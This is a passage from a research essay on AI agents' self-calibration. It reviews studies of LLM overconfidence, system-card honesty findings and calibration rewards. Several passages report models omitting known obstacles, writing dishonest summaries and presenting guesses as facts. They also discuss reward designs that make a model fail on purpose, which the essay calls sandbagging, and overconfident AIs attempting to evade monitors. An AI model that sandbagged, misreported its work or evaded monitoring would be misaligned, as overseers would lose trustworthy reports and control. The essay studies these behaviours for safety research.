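When r is more than 1.5 times c, the only stable population is one in which everybody overrates themselves by exactly ε. The figure of 1.5 comes from close matches, where the two capabilities differ by less than 2ε. If everybody overrates themselves by ε, the stronger rival always claims in such a match. The weaker one claims only when it underrates its opponent, which happens half the time. An individual therefore averages r − c/2 when it is the stronger and −c/2 when it is the weaker, or (r − c)/2 overall.

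Now suppose a newcomer underrates itself by ε. It never claims when it is the weaker and claims only half the time when it is the stronger, so it averages (r − c/2)/4. The overconfident individuals do better when

(r − c)/2 > (r − c/2)/4,

which simplifies to r > 1.5c. With r = 2 and c = 1, they average 0.5 and the newcomer 0.375. They pay for some fights they lose, but they rarely walk away from a prize they could have won. By a similar calculation, Johnson and Fowler show that they also keep out accurate newcomers whenever r exceeds c.

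Accuracy does better when fights do more harm. If r is between a third of c and 1.5 times c, and errors about rivals are small, an accurate population can be stable. If r is less than a third of c, underconfidence can take over. But when Johnson and Fowler let the errors follow a normal distribution, overconfidence was the only stable outcome when r/c was above about 0.7, and accuracy was stable only at one exact value of r/c. The more uncertain individuals were about their rivals, the larger the bias became.

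Agents that bid for the same job or bargain over a price might face payoffs like these. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), pairs of models argued against each other and estimated their chances of winning as they went. Only one side can win a debate, so the two estimates should average 50%. They averaged 73% at the start and 83% by the end. Even models that knew they had a 50% chance against an equal opponent raised their estimates to 57%. The models were overconfident in these debates, but the study did not test whether competition caused the overconfidence.

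Most of the work people give to agents isn't a contest of this kind. An agent fixing a software bug has no opponent who might back down, so overrating its ability doesn't win it anything a more cautious agent would miss. Developers can also choose what to reward, which evolution could not. If they train agents to compete, they can score the agents' estimates against the actual results.

Another objection is that the model uses a crude rule, under which individuals claim the prize only when they think they are stronger, however valuable it is. If r is large and c is small, claiming makes sense even at less than even odds, but an individual following this rule will do so only if it overrates itself. Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013), in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, criticize work of this kind for giving too little attention to the difference between biased beliefs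 and biased outcomes. An agent that can weigh r against c could keep accurate beliefs and lower its action threshold instead. However, a task-only reward would not favor either solution, since both produce the same claims. Johnson and Fowler suggest that evolution may have favored overconfidence because it is a shortcut that takes less effort than calculating risks, and training might produce the same shortcut.

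### Skill and calibration in people

Studies of experts suggest that good calibration depends at least as much on the kind of feedback people get as on their skill. *Calibration of Probabilities* (1981), a review of research up to 1980, found that weather forecasters are quite well calibrated. They typically have years of experience in stating probabilities, and they soon find out whether it rained. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, a textbook by Plous, reports that expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers, who also get regular feedback on their judgments, show little or no overconfidence. In a series of studies with more than 10,000 judgments, people without such practice were overconfident by roughly 10 to 15 percent when they predicted their own and others' behavior.

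Chess players get plenty of feedback, yet many of them still overrate themselves. Tournament players have a public Elo rating, which changes with their results and predicts how they will score against one another. *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* (Heck, Benjamin and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 3,388 players with an average of almost 19 years of tournament experience. On average, players thought their true ability was 89 points above their rating, which amounts to expecting to outscore an equally rated opponent by nearly two to one. A year later, only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the rating they thought they deserved, which suggests that most of them were not just improving faster than their ratings showed.

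The same survey gives the optimists some support, because the top-rated players were calibrated and the weakest players overrated themselves most. In an interview for APS Observer's *Is Overconfidence Avoidable?*, the psychologist David Dunning says that people who lack expertise also lack what they need to recognize that they lack it. If the same is true of agents, they might judge themselves better as they become more skilled. Part of the pattern may be statistical, though. A low rating partly reflects bad luck, so even players who knew their true strength would tend to look overconfident if their ratings were low.

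*Improving medical residents' self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy* (2021) tested whether feedback helps residents judge their own accuracy. In the study, 69 residents diagnosed 12 cases and rated their confidence. Feedback did not significantly reduce their overconfidence. They remained just as sure of their wrong diagnoses and became less confident in their correct ones.

The psychologists Sieck and Arkes had people use five pieces of information to judge whether prospective jurors favored physician-assisted suicide. Participants could consult an equation that was right 77% of the time, but they seldom did, and their judgments were less accurate than the equation's. Neither learning the outcomes nor ordinary feedback about their calibration reduced their overconfidence. Enhanced calibration feedback reduced it, and also led them to use the equation more and judge more accurately.

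Task-only reward is like a chess rating, which depends on the player's results and not on what the player expected. A calibration reward is closer to the feedback a weather forecaster gets from comparing each stated probability with the weather. The comparison supports the view that agents will need feedback on their estimates as well as their work. The analogy is limited, however, because people can ignore feedback and may prefer to think well of themselves, while training changes an agent directly and can use thousands of graded attempts. An agent that received a calibration reward might therefore learn faster than people do.

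Even if capability training teaches AI agents to judge their chances of success, they would learn this on tasks that developers set and grade. Agents get little practice at deceiving developers or disabling a monitor, and no regular feedback on such attempts, so overconfidence could last longest there. Among many AIs, the most overconfident might be the first to act.

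## Are more capable agents better judges of themselves?

If training for capability also teaches agents to judge their chances of success, newer and stronger models should judge better than older and weaker ones. Barkan and colleagues tested this in three experiments, giving the same tasks to many models that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic released in 2024 and 2025. Much stronger models have come out since, so the results only show how self-judgment changed up to late 2025.

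### Short coding problems

The first experiment used 1,140 short Python problems from a benchmark called BigCodeBench. Each model read a problem and estimated its chance of solving it in one attempt, and separately attempted the problem. The prompt for the estimate warned that a wrong prediction could lead to a very costly mistake. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning because a reasoning model could otherwise have worked out the whole solution before giving its estimate.

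Every model overestimated its success rate, though most gave somewhat higher estimates to problems they could solve. Barkan and colleagues ranked the models in each family by capability, using their scores on four standard tests of coding and knowledge. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily as capability rose, and AUROC seemed to rise. The Llama and GPT models showed no trend in either measure. However, the Claude models had more room to improve, and most still had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

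The second experiment offered the coding contracts described earlier, with a dollar at stake on each. Each model went through 512 sequences of nine contracts and could see how its earlier ones had turned out. The researchers built the sequences from 271 problems that all the models had solved and 193 that all had failed, covering every possible order of solvable and unsolvable problems. (They adjusted the set slightly for two models that came out later.)

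This design fixes every model's success rate at 50%, so any difference in overconfidence between models must come from their estimates. But the same problems were solvable or hopeless for all the models, so a model could do well by predicting what language models in general find hard, without any information about its own particular strengths.

Even on the ninth contract, every model's average estimate was above 50%. GPT-4.1's estimates hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lowered its estimates only a little, but by the fifth contract it was accepting about half of the offers and making money. Other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also became much more profitable.

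Better discrimination explains little of this gain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's AUROC did not rise, and the other improving models' rose only slightly. The models mostly became more cautious, which let them use information they already had. Suppose a model's estimates are good enough that 65% of the contracts in the higher-rated half are solvable. The model breaks even if it accepts every contract, but if it accepts only the higher-rated half, it earns 0.5 × (0.65 − 0.35), or 15 cents per offer, without learning anything new about which problems it can solve.

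More capable models tended to learn more from their failures, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model, and AUROC fell with experience in several smaller models.

### Judging a long task midway

In the third experiment, ten models worked on 499 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, with up to 70 tool calls per repair. After every call, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. The instructions stressed that the test measured the accuracy of these estimates, not whether the repair worked.

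Most models' estimates did not improve as the models got to know each task, contrary to what Barkan and colleagues expected. Every Sonnet model became more overconfident as it went on, and only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less so. Four of the ten models, all from OpenAI, had a significantly higher AUROC after finishing than after their first step.

In the Sonnet models, AUROC rose early in the task and then fell below its starting value. The models quickly became confident on tasks they would solve, which separated successes from failures. But their confidence also gradually rose on tasks they would fail, and the separation disappeared. An agent that treats work done as a sign of success would produce this pattern, because it also accumulates edits on repairs that fail. Several Sonnet models recovered some of their ability to tell successes from failures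 when asked to reflect on their submitted answers.

Reasoning models were no better than the others at judging their own chances of success, and sometimes worse. This counts somewhat against the view that capability training will teach the skill, since developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning to train models to reason. But the comparison is a weak test of training. GPT-5.1, for example, appears in it both with and without reasoning, and those two versions had the same training and differ only in how long the model thinks.

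### Reviewing a repair

Kaddour and colleagues tested three later models on harder repairs, which changed 107 lines across four files on average. A separate run of the same model estimated the chance that each attempt would succeed. When it reviewed the finished patch, GPT-5.2-Codex estimated a 73% chance of success on average, but only 35% of attempts succeeded. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77% and succeeded 22% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% and succeeded 27% of the time.

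The table compares three ways of asking: before the work, in an ordinary review of the patch, and in a review with instructions to look for bugs. Overconfidence is in percentage points, and small differences from the averages above are due to rounding.

| Model | Overconfidence: before | Review | Bug hunt | AUROC: before | Review | Bug hunt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35 | 39 | 26 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
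| Gemini 3 Pro | 77 | 55 | 40 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 20 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models were slightly better at telling successes from failures before the work than in the ordinary review, although the reviewer had more information. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. One task was to add a dark-mode option to a web browser. Before the work, the model estimated a 45% chance of success, because the task depended on knowing the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the software the browser is built on. After reading a tidy-looking patch that in fact failed, the model estimated 82%.

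These AUROC figures are imprecise because they come from only 100 tasks, with as few as 22 successes. The 95% interval for GPT-5.2-Codex runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and from 0.46 to 0.70 in the review. None of the differences between the before-work and review figures is statistically significant, and three differences would all fall in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time. The overconfidence is much too large to be explained by sampling error. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for successful attempts were below 30%.

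Asking several models for a second opinion would have helped little. Before the work began, all three agreed on whether an attempt would pass in 87% of cases, but they were right in only 13% of those cases. In a smaller test with 25 tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini both rated GPT-5.2-Codex's patches higher than Gemini's, by 23 and 19 points respectively, so favoritism toward their own work does not explain the problem either.

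The agents' estimates of their chances of success fell as they worked. From the first quarter of an attempt to the third, GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate dropped from 67% to 47%, which cut its overconfidence from 32 points to 12. But its AUROC was 0.53 at both stages, so its estimates got no better at distinguishing attempts that would succeed from those that would fail. Claude Opus 4.5's average dropped from 58% to 17%, which left it underconfident, and its confidence fell slightly more in attempts that went on to succeed. Only Gemini got better at telling successes from failures, with its AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64.

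The Sonnet models that Barkan and colleagues tested, by contrast, became more confident as they worked. This may be partly because those models were judging their own progress, while Kaddour and colleagues gave a partial record to a separate run and prompted it to look for signs of confusion. If framing can change estimates this much, a single average is a poor guide to what a model actually believes about its chances.

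Asking the models to look for bugs also lowered their estimates, but the benefit depended on the model. GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by 11 points on working patches and 12 on broken ones, so subtracting a constant would have worked as well. Gemini lowered its estimates by 5 points on working patches and 18 on broken ones, and Claude by 8 and 16. This suggests that Gemini and Claude found real faults, though neither model became significantly better, in the statistical sense, at telling working patches from broken ones.

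In one case, a patch for a library catalogue added a missing field to a list. An ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of working. The bug hunter noticed that a later function would leave the field out anyway and gave the patch a 25% chance, and it failed. The bug hunter's reviews cost 52 cents per patch, compared with 23 cents for ordinary reviews.

### How a higher success rate can hide poor self-judgment

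Overconfidence can fall just because an agent succeeds more often, as with the agent that predicts an 80% chance of success before every task. It also can't exceed the failure rate. A model that claims certainty every time is overconfident by 65 points if it solves 35% of its tasks, but by only 3 points if it solves 97%.

An agent can look well calibrated by luck when it estimates its own running time. In tests in 2026, Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.8, and Codex, running OpenAI's GPT-5.5, predicted how many minutes they would need to rebuild a program from its compiled version. Both tended to guess about an hour and a half, whatever the program. Claude Code looked well calibrated because it predicted 99 minutes on average and took 85, whereas Codex predicted 72 minutes and took 17.5.

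Neither Codex nor Claude Code could tell long jobs from short ones very well. When a job took twice as long, each agent's prediction typically rose by less than a fifth. If Codex had worked more slowly, its predictions would have looked about as good as Claude Code's.

Newer models made similar mistakes on a broader set of tasks drawn from 18 benchmarks. In runs that scored at least 95%, Claude Fable 5 overestimated its running time by a factor of 3.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol by a factor of 9.9. Overconfidence alone does not easily explain this pessimism about speed. The agents may instead lack information about their own performance and guess roughly from the task. Such guesses could overestimate running time and, on hard tasks, the chance of success.

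In the tests that involved rebuilding programs, the agents also scored their own work. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their scores by about 20 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also overestimated its scores, sometimes giving itself a score in the mid-90s when its true score was below 50. But Opus 5 usually underestimated its score, typically by more than 10 points.

Opus 5 scored 96.8% on these tasks, so it could not have overrated itself by more than about 3 points on average, even if it was as prone to overconfidence as older models. The older models also received the self-rating question together with the task, while the newer ones were asked "How well did you do?" in a separate message afterward, which may have hinted that something was wrong. When asked to rebuild the software that runs the programming language PHP, both newer models gave themselves about 70, but their true scores were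 7 and 14.5.

*Blind Spots* (2026) had models estimate their chances of success before starting command-line tasks. On the easier of two benchmarks, the frontier model GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 points, and two small models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, were overconfident by 22 and 38. This fits the view that more capable agents judge themselves better, although part of GLM-5.2's advantage may come from solving more of the tasks. The two small models are about the same size, yet their overconfidence differed by 16 points, compared with 9 points between GLM-5.2 and Tmax-9B, so something other than size must matter a good deal.

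All three models lowered their estimates on the harder benchmark, and their overconfidence grew by only two or three points. If a model had given the same estimate for every task on both benchmarks, its overconfidence would have grown by the full drop in its success rate. The models' estimates evidently reflected the second benchmark's greater difficulty, which is some information about their chances of success but does not identify which tasks within that benchmark they will fail.

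A fair comparison of older and newer models would give each one tasks that it solves about half the time, as the contract sequences did. AUROC also depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose a model's confidence estimates separate trivial problems from impossible ones but make no finer distinctions. Its AUROC will be 1 on a set of only those two kinds and 0.5 on a set of equally difficult problems. A higher AUROC on a different benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a newer model is better at predicting its own success.

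### Measurements on newer models and harder work

Later studies still find large gaps between estimates and success. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tested GPT-5.1 on five agent benchmarks with three methods of expressing uncertainty. The model was overconfident on every benchmark with every method, with expected calibration errors from 0.24 to 0.66. Asking for more detailed estimates also slightly reduced the average success rate across five models, from 28.6% with the simplest method to 27.0% with the most elaborate.

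*Last Step Matters* found that halfway through long web searches, agents estimated their chance of success at 77% on average but succeeded 31% of the time. The estimates were poor predictors of success until near the end, when they became much more informative. One model showed the same pattern with three different ways of asking for the estimate, so the way of asking is unlikely to be the cause.

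The hardest test used open problems in mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis, the study of curved shapes through differential equations. For each conjecture, the model estimated its probability of settling it, which had to be at least 50%. Many copies of the model then worked on the list for about three weeks, searching the literature, running calculations and reviewing one another's arguments.

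The researchers removed 13 entries because the problem was already solved or the model's version of it was flawed. On the remaining 87 conjectures, the estimates averaged 61.7%, which would mean about 54 solutions. The model settled nine, with proofs or counterexamples checked by computer.

| Model's estimate | Conjectures | Settled |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
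| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

Settling nine open conjectures takes far more skill than solving the coding problems of 2025, but the model was overconfident by 51 points, about as much as Gemini 3 Pro was when reviewing repairs. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by saying 50% every time or the roughly 0.09 by saying 10% every time.

The estimates were still useful for ranking the conjectures. The model settled 4 of the 17 it rated at 75% or higher (24%), compared with 5 of the other 70 (7%), so a mathematician with limited computing time would have done well to try the highest-rated ones first. The AUROC was 0.714, but with only nine successes, a standard approximation gives a wide 95% interval of roughly 0.52 to 0.91.

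The way the model chose the conjectures probably inflated its overconfidence. It picked the ones that looked promising from a very large supply of open problems, which produces the optimizer's curse. It might have been less overconfident about conjectures that somebody else had picked. The list also left out everything the model rated below 50%, so the experiment could not test whether the model recognizes hopeless problems.

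Khaitan and colleagues also report that the model repeatedly mistook a plausible first step for most of a proof. It gave its highest estimate, 90%, to a conjecture that it reduced to a set of inequalities but could not finish proving. Like the reviewer that trusted the tidy dark-mode patch, the model had something that looked like a solution and gave too little weight to the part it had not checked.

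Very capable models can still be badly overconfident, which counts against the idea that skill alone brings good self-judgment. Whether discrimination has improved is less clear, because no experiment here tested the 2025 models and the newest ones on the same tasks at similar success rates. But discrimination can improve, since Hathidara raised an agent's first-step AUROC from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70 by rewarding calibration.

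### What developers report about their newest models

When developers release a major model, they publish a system card describing how they tested it. The tests closest to this subject mostly concern honesty. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists tests of coding work and of a broken search tool under the heading of avoiding deceptive interactions with users. Such tests check whether an agent describes its work truthfully, but they do not measure how accurately it estimates its chances of success.

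Honesty has improved sharply in some tests. Digital Applied (2026), summarizing Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5, reports that the model's rate of dishonest code summaries was 4.6%, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. An agent that stops claiming success for work it knows is broken will make more accurate reports, but it may be no better at noticing when its work is broken.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception", and Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, repeats the card's finding that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. An agent that leaves out an obstacle it knows about looks overconfident to the user, but its judgment of its own chances may be sound and only its report at fault. Training it to estimate its chances better would not necessarily make it report the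 obstacles.

Anthropic's cards treat calibration as part of honesty. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the Claude Mythos Preview card, describes calibration as expressing appropriate uncertainty and not guessing when confidence is low. Mythos Preview did better than any earlier Claude model on nearly every honesty measure.

Results from real use of a later model were less encouraging. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 886 sessions in which its staff used Claude Mythos 5. The model's recurring failures included skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts. Skipping such checks matters for self-judgment because the agent misses an easy chance to find out whether its work is right. Because the review concentrates on failures, it does not establish how common they were or whether earlier models failed in the same way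 more often.

Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, comes closer to assessing self-knowledge. It describes an exercise, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), in which teams of experts used the model on demanding biology problems. Anthropic found the model very capable at reviewing literature and analyzing data but "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". Like earlier models, it overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing work. Novelty is much harder to grade automatically than code, which can be checked with tests, so a model gets less feedback that could correct this kind of mistake.

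## Does reward for success teach self-judgment, or must it be rewarded directly?

Training copies of the same model with different rewards can test the optimistic view more directly than comparing finished models. It shows whether a model rewarded only for success learns to judge its own chances, and what changes when the reward also depends on its estimates.

### What task-only reward leaves out

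Let Y be 1 if an attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let c be the agent's success estimate. Task-only reward is Y. Because this reward does not include c, it can affect c only indirectly.

Task-only reward can indirectly inflate the probability a model assigns to the words of its own answer, which researchers often treat as a measure of confidence. Suppose that, given what the model knows, answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B has a 40% chance. A model that learns by imitating examples will answer A about 60% of the time, so its word probabilities match the chance that A is right. Under task-only reward, the model does best by always answering A, so its probability of saying A rises to 100% even though A is still right only 60% of the time.

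Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. Unless something in the training keeps a model's responses varied, the best policy puts all its probability on a single rewarded response. They also trained Qwen3-8B on math problems with GRPO and tested it on a competition exam. Its accuracy improved, but its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its calibration error, counting only the bins where confidence exceeded accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

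Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) found a milder result in *Know When You're Wrong*, which compared three ways of training Qwen3-4B on the same data from seven benchmarks. They trained one version to imitate correct answers (supervised training), one with GRPO, and one with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. On some benchmarks, they measured confidence by asking the model whether its answer was correct and comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". On the others, they used the probability of the chosen answer.

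| Version | Accuracy | AUROC | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Xie and colleagues write that GRPO degraded the model's confidence, but the model's calibration error fell slightly, mainly because its accuracy rose. The original model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows that more reinforcement learning left it poorly calibrated, while supervised training largely fixed the problem.

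The repair made a practical difference when the model had to decide whether to look up a trivia question. Raising the action threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions the original model looked up only from 25% to 31%, because most of its confidence scores were close to 0 or 1. For the supervised model, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%.

### Why a value function is not self-knowledge

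Some training methods do compute success estimates. They use a value function, or critic, to predict how much reward an agent will earn from its current position. *TPPO* (2026) explains that when the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the critic is trained to predict the agent's probability of success. Training minimizes the squared difference between the prediction and the final reward, and the best prediction by that measure is the average reward from that position, which equals the probability of success.

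However, the critic is usually separate from the agent. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) describes the typical critic as a second copy of the language model that outputs a single number. Training subtracts this number from the reward. If the critic predicted 0.8, a success gives the agent's actions a credit of 0.2 and a failure gives them −0.8. These adjustments shape what the agent does, but nothing trains the agent to report the prediction.

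A critic can also be given information that the agent lacks. In one experiment, Venkatraman and colleagues gave the critic the completed grid of a Sudoku the agent was still solving. The critic doesn't have to be accurate either. In the kind of training they used, an inaccurate critic makes learning noisier without changing its average direction, so an agent can improve even when the critic's estimate of its chances is wrong. GRPO doesn't use a critic at all.

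Even an accurate critic may predict more than success. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the predicted reward often includes penalties, such as one for drifting too far from the original model. The correct prediction also changes during training, because the agent's chances of success change as it improves.

Still, a model may contain information about its chances of success that does not appear in its output. In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear formula to predict a model's success on a question from its internal activations and a measure of its uncertainty about its words. The formula predicted about as well as a separate critic the size of the model, and often better. It worked in math, coding and tool use, for models with up to 120 billion parameters. But it predicted success averaged over several attempts, so it does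 not show that a model can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

Hathidara found a similar gap in agents. Before training, the agents' stated estimates had AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.58 in three simulated environments, while a measure of how certain they were about their next words had AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.81. A calibration reward might therefore work quickly, since it would only have to teach the agents to base their stated estimates on information they already have.

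### Why the Brier reward favors honesty

The Brier reward, 1 − (c − Y)², makes the estimate count. If the true probability of success is p, the agent earns 1 − (1 − c)² with probability p and 1 − c² with probability 1 − p. Its average reward is

p[1 − (1 − c)²] + (1 − p)[1 − c²] = 1 − p + 2pc − c²,

which can be rewritten as

1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)².

Only the last term depends on c. It is zero when c equals p and negative otherwise, so the agent gets the most reward by stating its true chance of success.

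Squaring the error is essential. If the reward were 1 − |c − Y| and the true chance of success were 30%, an honest estimate would earn 0.58 on average, while a claim of certain failure would earn 0.70. A reward whose average is highest when the agent reports the true probability is called a proper scoring rule.

The agent can change the middle term, p(1 − p), by acting differently, but not by changing its estimate. The term is largest at even odds and zero when the outcome is certain. An agent that earns only the Brier reward can therefore get a perfect score by failing on purpose and predicting that it will fail.

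In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by adding a reward for success. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), gives a reward of Y − (c − Y)², where Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and c is the model's stated chance of success. If c equals the true chance, p, the reward averages p − p(1 − p), or p², which rises with p. The model therefore gets the highest average reward by maximizing its chance of success and reporting that chance accurately.

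They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would often lack information it needed. They tested it on similar questions and on six other datasets.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Other datasets: accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
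|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Task-only reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The task-only results are what one would expect if the model claimed near-certainty on every question. Its AUROC is at chance, and its calibration error equals its error rate on both sets. On HotpotQA its calibration improved only because it got more answers right. On the other datasets its accuracy hardly changed and its calibration got worse.

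RLCR improved both calibration and discrimination with little loss of accuracy. On math, calibration error was 0.26 after task-only training and 0.10 after RLCR. Asking the task-only model to analyze its uncertainty barely helped, lowering its calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was still 0.09 when it was told to skip the analysis, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

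The results on the other datasets show that trained self-judgment can carry over to questions the model was not trained on. This is some evidence that it could also carry over to acts nobody has graded, such as evading a monitor. But all these datasets consist of questions with checkable answers, and an error of 0.21 is still large.

### Do accuracy and calibration conflict?

Ma and colleagues argue that adding the two rewards together, as RLCR does, makes them conflict. Suppose a model gives a right answer with 90% confidence half the time and a wrong answer with 80% confidence the other half. Its average confidence is 85%, but its accuracy is 50%. Giving the right answer more often would improve its accuracy but also raise its average confidence. Giving the wrong answer more often would lower its average confidence toward 50%, because that answer comes with lower confidence.

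They prove that the two training directions conflict whenever a model is overconfident and its right answers tend to carry higher confidence. The proof treats the model's accuracy as a fixed target when it calculates the calibration step. In the example, though, raising accuracy to 75% would also improve calibration, by cutting overconfidence from 35 points to 12.5. The conflict also depends on each answer keeping its confidence level. A model that learned to state 20% confidence when giving the wrong answer could improve its calibration without giving that answer more often.

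Their remedy rewards the words of the solution for correctness and the words of the estimate for calibration, so neither reward affects the other part. Across five math benchmarks, it matched GRPO's accuracy and had a calibration error of 0.128, compared with 0.435 for the original model. RLCR was less accurate than GRPO in their tests.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) did not find that drop in accuracy. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, they trained the same Qwen3-8B model and measured 65.3% accuracy on math with RLCR and 64.2% with task-only reward. This result and the small differences Damani and colleagues found suggest that any conflict between accuracy and calibration depends on the details of training.

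### Rewards that encourage failure

A bad balance between the two rewards can do much more damage. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines when a model can earn more by answering wrongly on purpose. If a developer doubles the Brier penalty, the reward is Y − 2(c − Y)², and an honest model earns 2p² − p on average, which is negative when p is below one half. The model can earn zero by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence, so it earns more by deliberately failing every question it has less than an even chance of answering correctly.

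The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B trained on questions like those used for RLCR. The harder questions lacked passages the model needed. The logarithmic penalty, another proper scoring rule, punishes confident mistakes especially heavily.

| Reward | Failing on purpose pays when the chance is below | Accuracy: easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | Never | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
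| Success and Brier | Never | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Success and doubled Brier | 50% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Success and logarithmic | 65% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier only | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. Models sometimes answered "Unknown" with zero confidence. On one set of math problems the doubled penalty made almost no difference, while on another it reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

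The exploit is evidence of discrimination, because a model can fail mainly on hard questions only if it has some idea which ones are hard. It also looks like good calibration, since the model predicts failure and then fails. A developer who checked only whether estimates matched outcomes could miss the exploit, and would then be training the model to underperform deliberately, as sandbagging requires.

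### Two ways a sound reward can still fall short

A model can learn from a calibration reward only if it sometimes states the estimates that would earn a higher reward. Wang and colleagues sampled answers from three models before reinforcement learning and found that fewer than 5% came with a stated confidence below 50%, even though many answers were wrong. When they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its estimates stayed concentrated on a few high values.

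How strongly training pushes a model toward an estimate depends on how often the model already gives it. Suppose the true chance of success is 30% and the model outputs either 30% or 90%. The push toward 30% is about 25 times as strong when the model outputs 30% half the time as when it does so once in a hundred tries.

One solution is a round of supervised training before reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times and is trained to estimate the chance that each answer is right. The target for each estimate is halfway between the question's success rate and that answer's own result, which counts as 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If 40% of the answers are right, the target is 70% for a right answer and 20% for a wrong one. The model practices the full range of estimates equally often, and learns to give wrong answers low estimates without imitating the reasoning that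 led to those answers.

| Training | Math: AUROC | Calibration error | General reasoning: AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.719 | 0.344 | 0.657 | 0.469 |
| Task-only reward | 0.732 | 0.315 | 0.642 | 0.515 |
| RLCR | 0.824 | 0.145 | 0.694 | 0.312 |
| Supervised practice, then RLCR | 0.863 | 0.086 | 0.713 | 0.182 |

Reinforcement learning used only math problems. As in Damani and colleagues' experiment, rewarding only task success left calibration poor on the kind of task the model had practiced and made it worse on other tasks. The supervised practice improved all five calibration methods Wang and colleagues tried.

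The training algorithm can also undermine a proper scoring rule. Standard GRPO divides the rewards in each group by their standard deviation, so that every group has a similar influence. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and half the answers in a group predict 70% while the other half predict 90%. When the event happens, the 90% prediction scores slightly better. When it doesn't, the 90% prediction scores much worse, so 70% does better on average. Dividing by the standard deviation turns the small gain and the large loss into adjustments of the same size, so the 90% prediction gets +1 seven times out of ten and −1 three times, and training favors it.

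*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) found this effect in a model trained to predict the results of gene experiments. Standard GRPO produced a calibration error of 0.29, and removing the division cut it to 0.04. Two other methods, one with a value function and one without, also had an error of 0.04, so the value function made no visible difference. In these experiments, every answer in a group was scored against the same outcome. An agent's attempts at one task can end differently, so the bias may be weaker when agents predict their own success.

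### The closest test on tasks with many steps

All the experiments so far scored single answers or predictions. Hathidara scored an agent's estimate at every step against the eventual result of the whole attempt, which is closer to the problem long tasks pose. Hathidara trained the agent, Qwen2.5-7B, in two ways.

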